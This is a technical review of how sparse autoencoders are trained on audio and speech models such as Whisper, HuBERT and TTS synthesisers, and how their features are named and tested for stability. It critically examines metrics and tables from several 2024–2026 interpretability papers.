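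Hours of audio are a poor measure of how much data an SAE gets. In *Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models*, Diwan, Harwath and Choi (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3-TTS, a speech synthesiser that produces 12 time steps for each second of speech. They used only every third step, so about 2,800 hours of training audio gave them about 40 million activations, less than a tenth of the number in *AudioSAE*. Skipping steps loses less information than the drop in activations suggests, because neighbouring activations are similar.

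A synthesiser's residual stream contains both text and speech tokens, and an SAE may not reconstruct both equally well, so the researcher also has to choose which positions to use. Diwan and colleagues use only the speech positions, while *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for both text and speech features in CosyVoice 3.

### Normalising and shuffling

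Activations differ in length (the norm of the vector), and the reconstruction loss is a squared error. If one activation is twice as long as another, the same relative error counts four times as much. Aparin and colleagues avoid this by dividing each activation by its length:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

Normalizing the length of each activation vector makes training more stable and errors comparable across layers. However, the SAE doesn't learn the original length, so anyone who puts its reconstruction back into the audio model has to restore that length.

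A second adjustment is to subtract the average activation, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) does. The decoder bias $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$ can learn the average instead. The SAE in *AR&D* (2026), which analyses an audio-language model, has no decoder bias in its equations. An SAE without this bias has to use some of its features to supply the average in every frame, unless the activations already average zero.

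Consecutive frames usually come from the same speaker in the same room, and often from the same phoneme. If each batch came from a single recording, each training step would adjust the SAE to fit that recording. Aparin and colleagues therefore fill the buffer from many recordings and draw frames from it at random. Shuffling also helps with BatchTopK, which sets one limit on the total number of active features across all the frames in a batch.

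### Choosing the sparsity rule

*AudioSAE* compares TopK and BatchTopK with JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_j$ and learns it in training. Writing $z = W_{\mathrm{enc}}x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ for the encoder's output before the rule is applied,

$$f_j = \begin{cases} z_j & \text{if } z_j > \theta_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Feature values above the threshold pass through unchanged. Aparin and colleagues chose BatchTopK because they found it slightly better on both reconstruction and sparsity in preliminary tests. The difference was small enough that another rule might well do better on another model. Most of the other audio work uses plain TopK. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) also lists matching pursuit, a greedy method that repeatedly selects the decoder direction that best matches what remains of the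 activation and subtracts its contribution.

In their stability tests, Aparin and colleagues keep the $50n$ largest of the $6{,}144n$ feature values in a recording of $n$ frames, rather than switching to BatchTopK's fixed threshold after training. The same moderate activation could therefore be kept in a quiet recording and dropped in a busy one.

### Dictionary size and number of active features

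Aparin and colleagues tried expansion factors of 8 and 32, each with 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200 active features per frame. Allowing more active features reduced the error, but quadrupling the dictionary size made little difference. For HuBERT, the smaller dictionary was slightly better when few features were active. A higher share of features in the larger dictionary never became active, although the total number that did still grew.

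The final settings were an expansion factor of 8 and an average of 50 active features per frame, or 0.8% of the 6,144 features for Whisper small. They were chosen as a compromise between error, sparsity and memory, before the tests of whether people could interpret the features.

In Qwen3-TTS, the best dictionary size depended heavily on the layer. Diwan and colleagues balanced reconstruction quality against the share of inactive features, with these results:

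| Layer (of 28) | Expansion factor | Features | Share active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1,024 | 9.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 2,048 | 4.7% |
| 14 | 2 | 2,048 | 4.7% |
| 19 | 4 | 4,096 | 2.3% |
| 26 | 12 | 12,288 | 0.8% |

All five SAEs have 96 active features per token. A large dictionary apparently could not stay in use at the early layers, so copying an expansion factor from one layer to another is risky. Diwan and colleagues copied the setting for layer 19 to five other synthesisers without a separate search, so their comparisons between models partly depend on how well that setting suited each one.

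### Training and checking the reconstruction

The training is routine. Aparin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0002, reduced to zero over the last fifth of the run. They trained the SAEs for all layers at the same time, because running the audio model takes most of the compute and one pass produces the activations of every layer.

To see whether training has lasted long enough, one can compare the features halfway through with those at the end. *AudioSAE* does this by looking at when features are active. For two features $a$ and $b$,

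$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{frames in which both are active}}{\text{frames in which at least one is active}}$$

and the features match if $\chi$ is above 0.5. On LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, 4,650 of the 6,144 features in Whisper's layer 12 had a match between step 100,000 and step 200,000. In layer 1, only 1,277 did. HuBERT shows the same pattern, with 4,340 in layer 12 and 1,532 in layer 1. The SAEs for the late layers had mostly settled, while those for the first layers may still have been changing. Features that are never active on LibriSpeech count as unmatched, so dead features could explain part of the difference.

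After training, the first thing to check is the reconstruction error. The emotion-control SAE in a speech synthesiser reached a normalised error of 0.129 with 32 of its 4,096 features active. If that error follows the usual definition, in which always predicting the average activation scores 1, the SAE recovers about 87% of the variance.

A stricter test is to replace the activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs. On clean LibriSpeech recordings, this raised Whisper small's word error rate only from 5.1% to 5.2%, even though the SAE used just 50 features per frame.

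Even when the transcript barely changes, the model may behave differently on other audio. *AudioSAE* reports in its appendix that Whisper mistakes 51% of clips from WHAM, a set of background-noise recordings, for speech. Inserting the SAE without steering lowers this rate to 36%, but lowers the rate on two other sets of non-speech audio by only 2 or 3 points. Aparin and colleagues could not explain the large drop. The main table, however, gives 51% for Whisper with the SAE inserted, so one of the two tables is probably mislabelled.

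HuBERT produces no transcript, so the test has to use a classifier. Aparin and colleagues trained classifiers on the rebuilt activations to recognise gender, background noise, accent and emotion. Accuracy did not fall, and on emotion it may have improved. This test is lenient because a set of features can preserve such information without having isolated any concept. When Diwan and colleagues let a classifier use every available feature, it predicted properties such as pitch and energy better from projections onto random directions than from SAE features, on average and in all six synthesisers.

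### One vector per frame or one per recording

*AudioSAE* trains on single frames. *Sparse Autoencoder Insights on Voice Embeddings* (Pluth, Zhou and Gurbani, 2025) instead trains on one vector per recording. The vectors come from TitaNet, a network that identifies speakers by their voice. TitaNet processes the recording with convolutions, pools statistics over time, and outputs 192 numbers for a recording of any length.

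For training data, Pluth and colleagues cut customer-service calls into segments of 4 to 8 seconds and computed about 1.1 million vectors from roughly 29,000 speakers. Whisper would produce more than 300 million frames from the same audio, which totals around 1,800 hours. With only 1.1 million training examples, the dictionaries had to stay small. Pluth and colleagues tried up to 1,200 features but left out the largest SAEs as under-trained. The largest SAE they report has about three times as many features as the vector has entries.

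They first tried to identify each feature by listening to recordings that activated it, but could rarely hear what the recordings had in common. They then labelled some recordings by language, and others as speech or hold music, and used a classifier to find the most useful feature. In an SAE with 200 features, 20 of them active, one feature detected Spanish with a precision of 99.2% (the share of recordings activating it that were Spanish) and a recall of 95.5% (the share of Spanish recordings that activated it). Another feature detected hold music with a precision of 92.3% and a recall of 99.1%.

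The "Spanish" feature may respond partly to accent. Pluth and colleagues report that 91% of the English recordings that wrongly activated it seemed to come from native Spanish speakers. The feature's precision implies only about three such errors in the test set, so the 91% must include other recordings. An accent feature would make sense in a network trained to tell voices apart.

With 300 features instead of 200, the SAE split its Spanish feature into one for men and one for women, and the recall of the best single feature fell to about 70%. A drop in single-feature recall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a larger SAE has lost the concept. A feature for English, which dominated the training data, never appeared. Pluth and colleagues suggest that the SAE treats English as the default and uses a feature only to mark a departure from it. The decoder bias could make this possible by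 supplying what the average recording contains. If so, an SAE can reconstruct a common concept well without having a feature for it.

Pluth and colleagues also changed the Spanish feature and measured whether the rebuilt vector was closer to the average Spanish vector (positive values) or the average English one (negative values). Setting the feature to −1 in Spanish recordings moved their average from 0.160 to −0.520, far past the −0.091 average of real English recordings. The experiment is also weak evidence about TitaNet, because it measures only the output of the SAE's decoder, which adds the feature's direction by construction.

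Pooling suits properties that last for the whole recording, such as language or the speaker's voice. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains on one vector per utterance, to study accents. Pooling works less well for short events because it removes their timing and weakens their signal. If a laugh takes up half a second of a six-second clip, a simple average contains the laughter direction at a twelfth of its strength, and a feature for it may not be among the $k$ largest.

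Training on frames allows both frame-level and recording-level analysis, because one can pool the feature values afterwards. Aparin et al. and Diwan et al. take each feature's maximum over the recording, so a feature that is strong for only half a second keeps its full value. The maximum is sensitive to stray activations, as are the clip-level counts in *AudioSAE*.

### How a failed run shows

A run that ends in NaN is easy to notice. Dead features, which are never active over a long stretch of data, only show up if someone counts them. With TopK, a feature that is never among the $k$ largest contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the loss gives it no signal to change. Gao and colleagues proposed an additional loss, AuxK, which *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies to a speech encoder:

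$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AuxK}} = \lVert (x - \hat{x}) - W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(\mathrm{aux})}\, z^{(\mathrm{aux})} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of the activation that the active features did not reconstruct, and $z^{(\mathrm{aux})}$ contains the values of inactive features. Training the inactive features to predict this missing part can make them useful.

The number of dead features varies across audio SAEs. Sadov's TopK SAE had many despite this loss. Pluth and colleagues switched from ReLU to TopK because much of the dictionary was dead with ReLU. The emotion-control SAE had no dead features, where a feature counts as dead after a million tokens without activity. Aparin and colleagues used no additional loss and still had at least twice as many live features as activation dimensions. With EnCodec, the two numbers were only about equal, so they dropped that model. However, *Learning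 Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did train SAEs on similar compressed representations.

An SAE can also waste features on duplicates. *AudioSAE* counts a feature as a duplicate if it matches another in the same SAE by the measure $\chi$, which the paper also uses to compare runs with different random starting values. On LibriSpeech, about 4% of Whisper's features in layers 10 and 12 are duplicates, compared with 12–13% in layers 1, 4 and 7. On music, the share in layer 1 rises to 22%. HuBERT has far fewer duplicates in its early layers. The measure depends only on when features are active, so it would also count two features for different aspects of music that nearly always occur together, and the true redundancy may be lower.

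The most deceptive failure is an SAE that passes the reconstruction test on familiar audio and damages the model elsewhere. In their later work on Whisper's hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues used the *AudioSAE* checkpoints and measured error rates with the SAE inserted but no steering, averaged over layers. The figures are percentages of wrong words for English and wrong characters for Chinese:

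| Test set | Whisper small | With SAE | Whisper large-v3 | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean (English) | 3.50 | 3.67 | 2.11 | 6.55 |
| LibriSpeech other (English) | 10.28 | 8.94 | 4.02 | 10.06 |
| FLEURS (English) | 9.60 | 8.81 | 5.75 | 11.55 |
| FLEURS (Chinese) | 21.96 | 30.43 | 9.29 | 19.09 |
| AISHELL-1 (Chinese) | 26.98 | 36.04 | 10.54 | 21.05 |

Aparin and colleagues attribute the Chinese errors to the training data, which they say contained no Chinese speech. That fits the results for Whisper small, where English error rates barely rise and on two test sets fall. It can't fully explain the results for large-v3, where the error rate on clean English triples. The average over layers probably hides large differences. When Aparin and colleagues steered through the SAE at layer 26 alone, the error rate on clean LibriSpeech was only 2.27%, so most of the damage to English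 must come from other layers. The error rate on Chinese FLEURS was still 21.47% at layer 26, although that run included steering as well as the SAE.

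## Finding out what a feature responds to and naming it

The SAEs for Whisper small's encoder have 6,144 features per layer, or 73,728 in total. A researcher can start naming them just by listening, but methods that can cover thousands of features also need aligned transcripts, labelled recordings or other models.

### Listening to the strongest examples

To name a feature, Aparin and colleagues listen to the recordings in which it is most active, taken from a reference set of 1,000 recordings of read speech, expressive speech and everyday sounds. At two minutes per feature, one layer would take about 200 hours, so people usually check only a small selection of features. The names also depend on one listener's judgement, so it helps to publish the evidence. Mozilla's *insider whisper*, for example, links to an online demo where readers can check individual neurons of Whisper tiny.

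The listener also has to guess which part of a clip mattered. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, tackled this problem for sound classifiers by playing back only the part of a recording that supported the classifier's decision. Their method uses non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product of two matrices without negative entries:

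$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a spectral pattern, such as the overtones of a siren, and the matching row of $H$ gives its strength over time. Parekh and colleagues learned 100 patterns from ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 five-second recordings in 50 classes, and kept them fixed. They then trained a small network to read the classifier's hidden layers and produce a new $H$. The training loss favours an $H$ that rebuilds the spectrogram, predicts the classifier's output and has few large entries. The patterns that contribute most to the predicted class form the explanation, and a mask extracts each one from the recording:

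$$X_k = \frac{w_k h_k^{\top}}{\sum_l w_l h_l^{\top}} \odot X$$

At each time and frequency, the fraction is the share that belongs to pattern $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The result is then converted back to sound.

When Parekh and colleagues removed the selected patterns from ESC-50 recordings, the classifier's probability for its chosen class fell by a median of 0.113. Removing the same number of random patterns hardly changed it. In a test with 15 listeners on recordings of New York streets, the explanations did better than an earlier method's for music, dogs and alert signals, but worse for machinery impacts. The method's main weakness is that the small network agreed with the classifier's first choice on only 65.7% of ESC-50 recordings, so about a third of the explanations come from a network that would have chosen a different class.

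The design resembles an SAE whose decoder produces sound. Every unit is audible by construction, but the units are patterns in the recordings and may not correspond to anything the classifier represents. SAE features come from the model's own activations but have no sound of their own, so they have to be interpreted from the recordings that activate them.

### Averaging spectrograms

Averaging is a quick way to see what the recordings that most activate a feature have in common. Aparin and colleagues cut a one-second window of the mel spectrogram around each active frame in these recordings and average the windows entry by entry. Anything that occurs at the same time and frequency in most windows remains visible, and the rest blurs.

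They used this method to look for features that mark boundaries in speech. Most of the energy should lie to the right of the centre at a beginning and to the left at an end. In HuBERT's layer 11, feature 3249 has the first pattern and feature 3081 has the second. Similar features appeared in several layers of both HuBERT and Whisper.

The main text of *AudioSAE* describes the two features as detecting the beginning and end of speech, but its appendix says the search was for the beginning and end of words. The averages fit the first description better. Words in fluent speech usually follow each other without silence, so a feature for word beginnings would have energy on both sides of the centre. This kind of search would probably miss Sadov's word-boundary feature in Whisper tiny, which was active even without a pause.

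The method suits sounds with a fixed shape. Laughs differ in pitch and rhythm, so the average of many laughs is likely to be blurred even if the feature detects laughter perfectly. If a feature responds to two different sounds, the average may resemble neither.

### Aligning features with phonemes

For speech, a forced aligner can replace the listener. It uses a recording and its transcript to find when each phoneme begins and ends. Aparin and colleagues aligned 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a set of audiobook readings, and gave a feature a phoneme label if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the frames in which the feature was active. They then tested the labels on the last encoder layer of each model, again with 1,000 LibriTTS recordings. The labels matched the correct phoneme in 92% of frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT.

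These scores depend on a lenient rule. A frame counts as correct if at least one active feature has the right label, however many others have a wrong one. Suppose the labels were random choices from 40 phonemes. With 10 labelled features active in a frame, the chance of at least one match would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{39}{40}\right)^{10} \approx 22\%$$

With 50 labelled features, it would be 72%. The SAEs have about 50 active features per frame, although not all of them have a phoneme label and a threshold excludes the weakest. *AudioSAE* gives no baseline, such as the score with shuffled labels, so it is hard to know how much of the 92% comes from accurate labels. A stricter test would require the features to agree on a single phoneme for each frame.

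The labelling rule also uses only the phoneme in the current frame, so a feature for an upcoming consonant might get no label because it may be active during many different vowels. Repeating the alignment a few frames earlier and later would help find such features.

In *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, Parra (2025) tried to find phonetic detectors without labels. Parra trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on the last feed-forward step of a large HuBERT model, using about four hours of speech from TIMIT. The SAE has 4,096 features, about 3% of which are active at a time. Parra picked the ten features whose activation varied most and plotted when each was above its 99th percentile. The plots show short bursts, which Parra compares to the spikes of nerve cells.

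The threshold produces much of this pattern. Every feature exceeds its 99th percentile in 1% of frames, so every plot looks sparse, and the frames above the threshold tend to come in groups because neighbouring frames have similar activations. Averaging each feature over TIMIT's phonetic classes gives better evidence of what it responds to. Four features responded most strongly to affricates, the class that includes "ch" and "j". Three others were active for every class, so high variance is a poor guide to whether a feature has a single meaning.

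Parra gives no accuracy figures for these detectors, and the class averages rely on labels. The paper concludes that some labelled data would be necessary to interpret the features fully. The model is a version of HuBERT that was further trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech, so some of the phonetic structure in its last layer may come from the transcripts.

### Matching features to labels

Researchers can also use labelled recordings to find features for sounds other than phonemes, such as whispering and laughter. Aparin and colleagues take each feature that is active in recordings with a given label and test it as a detector for that label. They try thresholds in steps of 0.1 between the feature's lowest and highest values and keep the feature if any threshold gives an F1 score above 0.5.

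The feature that best matches whispering is 6106 in HuBERT's layer 4, with an F1 score of 0.6. If its precision and recall are equal, four in ten of its detections are false and it misses four in ten whispered recordings. The score may be too high, because the search tries thousands of features at many thresholds and keeps the best result. Testing the feature on a second set of recordings would show whether it is.

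No feature reliably matched animal sounds or breathing. Aparin and colleagues suggest that the models spread these concepts over many features. That could be true of breathing, but "animal sounds" may be too broad a label to match a single feature. A crow sounds very different from a cat, so an SAE could have a good feature for each without having one that covers both.

Failing to find a feature that matches a concept is weak evidence that the information is missing. *analysis of whisper tiny using sparse autoencoders* reports that an SAE with an expansion factor of 3 had no feature that separated male from female speakers, though a few features differed between accents in a small dataset. Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) found that the SAE features of pretrained audio models together retain the information needed to classify singing techniques, which can be true without a separate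 feature for each technique.

A good reconstruction does not make features more likely to match a concept, either. *Faithful Is Not Interpretable* examines seven audio encoders with several methods, including transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the next layer's activations instead of rebuilding the current ones. Some transcoders explained up to 99.8% of the variance, but across the layer transitions, explained variance correlated only weakly (0.123) with how specific the features were to one class.

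Label matching does not require an SAE at all. *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to single entries of the activations in Whisper small and in mHuBERT-147, a relative of HuBERT that learned from 147 languages. It measures how well an entry separates languages $A$ and $B$ by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation:

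$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{s}$$

Fifteen languages, with 300 utterances each, give 105 language pairs to compare. Some entries separate many pairs, and others are useful for a particular pair. The best single entry is a natural baseline for any SAE feature that supposedly represents a language.

Labels can also be used earlier, during training. *Disentangling Linguistic and Paralinguistic Information with Routed Sparse Autoencoders* uses them to divide the active features into two groups, one for what someone says and one for how they say it. The SAE learns to rebuild the activations and solve labelled tasks at the same time. The features then don't have to be sorted into the two groups afterwards, but each one still needs a name, and the training is no longer unsupervised.

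### Automatic naming with captions

All these methods need either a listener or a list of labels. Captioning models can replace both. *AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) used captioning models to describe individual neurons in sound classifiers before anyone had applied the idea to audio SAEs.

One method first has SALMONN, an audio-language model, describe every clip in ESC-50. For each neuron, the language model Llama 2 then summarises what the most activating clips have in common and does the same for the least activating ones. The method deletes any point in the first summary that closely resembles a point in the second, and the remaining points form the neuron's description. For example, if none of the recordings contains noise, both summaries may mention clear sound, so the method deletes that point.

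Wu and colleagues also tested three ways of choosing a name from a fixed list. The first compares each candidate name with the written descriptions of all clips and picks the name whose similarities best follow the neuron's activations. The second does the same with the audio itself, using CLAP, a model that places sounds and texts in a shared vector space so that a recording lies close to its description. The third asks Llama 2 to pick a name that fits the summary. In the last layer of a classifier each neuron stands for a known class, so the correct names are available:

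| Correct names, last layer | AST | BEATs, fully fine-tuned | BEATs, only last layer trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 100% | 76% | 58% |
| CLAP | 96% | 74% | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 72% | 52% | 16% |

AST and BEATs are transformers for general sounds. AST learned from labelled recordings, and BEATs learned by predicting hidden parts of its input. Wu and colleagues attribute BEATs' lower scores to its classification errors, since a neuron that responds to the wrong clips is hard to name correctly.

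Neurons inside the network have no correct names. Wu and colleagues first hired people online to describe the clips, but found the results unsatisfactory and did the rating themselves. For 120 neurons in AST, they gave the summaries 3.49 out of 5 and the names chosen with CLAP 2.73. They are not ideal judges of their own method, but they published the clips so that others can check.

Their pruning experiment is a harder test. For each class, they removed every neuron whose name included that class and measured how much the classifier's confidence changed. With names chosen by the written-description method, AST's confidence fell by 7.18 on the target class and 7.41 on the others, so the names did not single out neurons specific to the class. With words taken from the summaries, it fell by 10.73 and 6.83. The written-description method had named every neuron in the last layer correctly, but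 it failed in the middle of the same network.

Aparin and colleagues use a simpler version for SAE features. They take all frames in which a feature exceeds 0.1, join them, and cut the result into two-second pieces. A captioning model describes each piece, and GPT-4o mini combines the captions into one name. They present the resulting names, such as "ringing alarms", "birds chirping" and "guitar playing", as concepts missing from the dataset annotations. The bird example is surprising because ESC-50, one of the sources of their reference set, has a class for birds.

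The method did poorly on speech. For example, it named a feature for the syllable "ba" "a man is speaking". The captioning model learned mainly from music and general sounds, so it has little vocabulary for phonetics. Joining the frames makes the task harder. If a phoneme lasts 80 milliseconds, a two-second piece contains 25 fragments of it, possibly from 25 speakers. Aparin and colleagues note that the model may caption this as a conversation. Because most of the recordings are speech, a feature that is weakly active everywhere also tends to get a speech name, which can hide a rarer sound that activates it strongly.

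### Choosing which clips to caption

*AR&D* keeps the clips whole and concentrates on selecting the right ones. It names SAE features in the language-model part of Qwen2-Audio, using about 118,000 clips of general sounds and emotional speech both to train the SAE and to find examples. For each feature, it gives every clip a score:

$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

Here $\mu$ is the feature's mean activation over the clip's tokens and $c$ is the share of tokens in which the feature is active. The purpose is to avoid clips where a feature is strong for only a moment. Two clips of 10 tokens show the effect:

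| Activation of the feature | Mean | Share of tokens active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 in one token | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 in eight tokens | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.384 |

The first clip has the higher mean, but the second has a score almost eight times as high.

This rule puts brief sounds at a disadvantage. If a feature has activation $a$ in $n$ of $T$ tokens and is inactive elsewhere, its score is

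$$r = \frac{a\,n}{T}\cdot\frac{n}{T} = a\left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{2}$$

Halving the length of a sound divides the score by four. A half-second bark in a ten-second recording scores $a/400$, while the same bark in a one-second recording scores $a/4$. The score is used to compare clips for the same feature, so a feature for barking can still get the right name if the data include short recordings or dogs that bark continuously. But a steady hum that activates the feature weakly can easily outrank a single loud bark.

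The next step selects features that seem to have one meaning. For each feature, the pipeline takes the four clips with the highest scores, $H$, and the four with the lowest, $L$. It converts them to CLAP vectors and computes the average similarity between clips within each set, $E_H$ and $E_L$. The monosemanticity score is

$$m = \frac{E_H - E_L}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma$ is the pooled standard deviation of the similarities and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. A feature scores well if its top clips sound alike to CLAP and its bottom clips do not. Most clips probably have a score of exactly zero for a sparse feature, in which case the choice of the bottom four is arbitrary.

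The pipeline keeps the 5,000 features with the highest $m$. The audio-language model SeaLLM-Audio-7B then captions each feature's top four clips, and Llama 3 70B describes the sound concept the captions share. This description becomes the feature's name.

To evaluate the names, the researchers compared them with the labels of FSD50K, a collection of everyday sounds. A name and a label could match if their CLAP similarity was above 0.7, and each name could match at most one label. The F1 scores were:

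| Basis for the names | F1 |
|---|---|
| Raw activation entries, without an SAE | 0.08 |
| SAE features, random clips | 0.15 |
| SAE features, mean activation only | 0.42 |
| SAE features, share of tokens only | 0.45 |
| SAE features, product of the two | 0.60 |

The comparison between 0.42 and 0.60 is the most useful, because both results use SAE features and differ only in how the clips were ranked. Ranking by the product seems to select better examples for this dataset. The result for raw entries is less informative. Names based on random clips did better, which suggests that the procedure works poorly for raw entries. A raw entry can be above zero in about half of all tokens whatever the sound, in which case the share of active tokens hardly distinguishes one clip from another.

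The evaluation uses CLAP twice, first to select features whose top clips are similar and later to check whether the features' names match the labels. A feature for something that CLAP represents poorly, such as a rising intonation, may be dropped at the first step and so never count as a failure at the second. The F1 score therefore measures how well the pipeline names concepts that CLAP already represents well.

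The comparison between layers is also unreliable. One table in *AR&D* gives the highest monosemanticity scores for layers 5, 16 and 26 as 9.17, 9.31 and 9.33. Another gives the same three scores for expansion factors of 4, 8 and 16, all at layer 26. The second table also gives layers 5 and 16 scores of only 7.01 and 7.85 with an expansion factor of 8. The first table may therefore show results for different expansion factors, mislabeled as layers. If so, its F1 scores of 0.49, 0.55 and 0.60 are not evidence that deeper layers have clearer features. The 0.60 would also come from a larger SAE than the one in the other rows, so 0.55 would be the fair figure to compare with 0.42.

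Human ratings score the names without relying on CLAP, although selecting the features still depends on it. Expert annotators listened to the representative clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated how well the automatic names fitted. The average was 4.29 out of 5, against 2.13 for names based on raw activations. This is good evidence that captions and a language model can summarise four clips, but weaker evidence that the names fit the features, because the annotators heard the same kind of clips that had produced the names. Clips that activate a feature moderately would be a better test, as would steering, which *AR&D* also tries for emotion and gender.

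## Testing whether the features are stable and separate

A feature with a convincing name may still appear in only one training run. It may also be one of several hundred features that each represent part of the same concept, so changing it alone does little. An SAE can pass a test for one of these problems and fail a test for the other.

### Agreement between training runs

Aparin and colleagues compare SAEs trained from different random starts using the overlap measure $\chi$ (intersection over union), which they also use to search for duplicates. Two features match if they are active together in more than half of the frames in which either is active.

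The rule is fairly strict, since two features that are each active in 900 frames must share more than 600 of them to match. Unrelated features almost never match by chance. If each is active in a share $p$ of frames, their expected overlap is about $p/(2-p)$, which exceeds 0.5 only when both are active more than two-thirds of the time. But the rule can miss real matches. Suppose the second run splits a feature into two equal halves, much as the Spanish feature of Pluth and colleagues split into one for men and one for women. Each half then overlaps with the original by exactly 0.5, so neither counts as a match.

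These are the numbers of features with a match, out of 6,144:

| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, two random starts, speech | 419 | 1,768 | 2,930 | 4,295 | 3,164 |
| HuBERT, two random starts, everyday sounds | 447 | 1,395 | 2,292 | 2,725 | 1,826 |
| HuBERT, two random starts, music | 363 | 1,517 | 2,537 | 3,390 | 2,267 |
| HuBERT against Whisper, speech | 50 | 95 | 65 | 125 | 180 |

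*AudioSAE* reports in its abstract that agreement between random starts is over 50%. On speech, layers 10 and 12 exceed 50% (70% and 51%), but layers 4 and 1 reach only 29% and 7%. On everyday sounds, no layer in the table reaches 50%. The tables list a second random start only for HuBERT, so the figure does not cover Whisper.

Dead features and unfinished training may explain part of the disagreement at layer 1. If the layer 1 SAE had only 1,536 live features, the minimum that Aparin and colleagues report, the match rate among them would be 27%. Whatever the cause, a name for a feature in the published layer 1 SAE describes that SAE more than it describes HuBERT.

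The lower numbers for sounds and music are harder to interpret because those samples are much smaller, with fewer than 90,000 frames each, compared with about 750,000 (just over four hours) for speech. A rare feature may be active in only a handful of frames in the smaller samples, so whether it has a match can depend on one or two of them.

Agreement is lowest in the layers that contain some of the most interesting features. The best detector for whispering is in HuBERT's layer 4, and the laughter features are in layers 1 to 6. Singing techniques are also much easier to read from HuBERT's layer 3 than from its last layer. A user who picks a late layer because its features are repeatable may therefore miss the concept they want. *Listening at the Right Layer*, a study of frozen audio encoders, found that relying on the final layer lowered scores by at least 10 points in about half of the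 combinations of encoder and task. Aparin and colleagues do not report whether the whispering and laughter features reappeared in the second run, which would be more useful to know than the average for the layer.

Stability also depends on how many of the SAE's features are active at a time. In text models, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of features were stable with 64 active, and almost none with 256. The figures in *AudioSAE* all come from SAEs with an average of 50 active features, so they may not hold for SAEs with more or fewer.

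### Agreement between layers and between models

Few HuBERT features persist from layer to layer, although many might be expected to because each layer adds to the residual stream. On speech, only 92 features in layer 1 have a match in layer 4, and 453 in layer 7 have one in layer 10. The number rises to 1,466 between layers 10 and 12, but that gap is one layer shorter. Whisper has 921 matches between layers 1 and 4, and 2,692 between layers 10 and 12. However, its early SAEs contain many more duplicates than HuBERT's, and several duplicates can match the same partner.

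HuBERT and Whisper share almost no features by this measure. At layer 12, 180 HuBERT features have a match in Whisper on speech, 13 on everyday sounds and 6 on music. Aparin and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the different training data and objectives. That is probably part of the explanation, since 3,164 features at the same layer match when only the random starting values change.

The measure also requires matching features to be active at nearly the same time. If each model has a feature that is active for four frames in response to the same phoneme, but one starts a frame later than the other, they share three of five frames and match at 0.6. If it starts two frames later, they share two of six and fail at 0.33. Both models had features at layer 12 whose phoneme labels fitted about 90% of frames by the lenient rule of the labelling test, so the models may represent many of the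 same sounds at slightly different times. Allowing a shift of a few frames before computing $\chi$ would show how much of the gap is due to timing. The present measure counts only features that respond to the same frames, so 180 could be well below the number of shared concepts.

### Keeping and removing features

To test separation, Aparin and colleagues rank the features by how well each one distinguishes the classes in a labelled task. They use the Fisher score, which is high when a feature's average differs a lot between classes relative to its variation within each class. They then run two experiments. Top-$k$ probing keeps the $k$ highest-ranked features, sets the rest to zero, rebuilds the activations and trains a classifier on the result. Unlearning instead sets the $k$ highest-ranked features to zero and keeps the rest.

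Each concept appears to be spread across many features. The classifier needs 10 to 150 features to tell men from women or clean speech from noisy speech, and 500 to 3,000 for the five-way tasks, accent and emotion. Erasing a property completely requires removing about 2,000 features, a third of the dictionary. Keeping or removing the top-ranked features changes the classifier's performance faster than keeping or removing random ones, so the ranking does find relevant features.

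In the two-way tasks, recognising a concept takes few features and erasing it takes many. For accent, the main example in the paper, the two numbers are of the same order, since recognising it also takes at least several hundred features. Aparin and colleagues give two explanations, redundancy and distributed encoding. If a concept is redundant, small groups of features can each stand in for the others, whereas if it is distributed, no small group is sufficient. The results for gender and noise fit redundancy better, and those for accent, which shows in vowels, consonants and intonation, fit distribution. One could check by removing the best 150 features and repeating top-$k$ probing on the remainder. If the next 150 did equally well, the concept would be redundant. Plain copies cannot account for any redundancy, because fewer than 4% of the features in the last layers are duplicates by the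 overlap measure.

A third possibility is that each remaining feature contains only a faint trace of the concept. Suppose that 1,000 features are left and that the average of each differs between two classes by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any one of them would classify recordings with about 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. If they vary independently, adding them up gives a difference of $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ standard deviations and an accuracy of about 94%, even though none of them would be a useful accent feature by itself. Complete erasure is therefore a much harder test than most uses of an SAE require, and failing it does not show that the strongest features are poor tools for finding or steering the concept.

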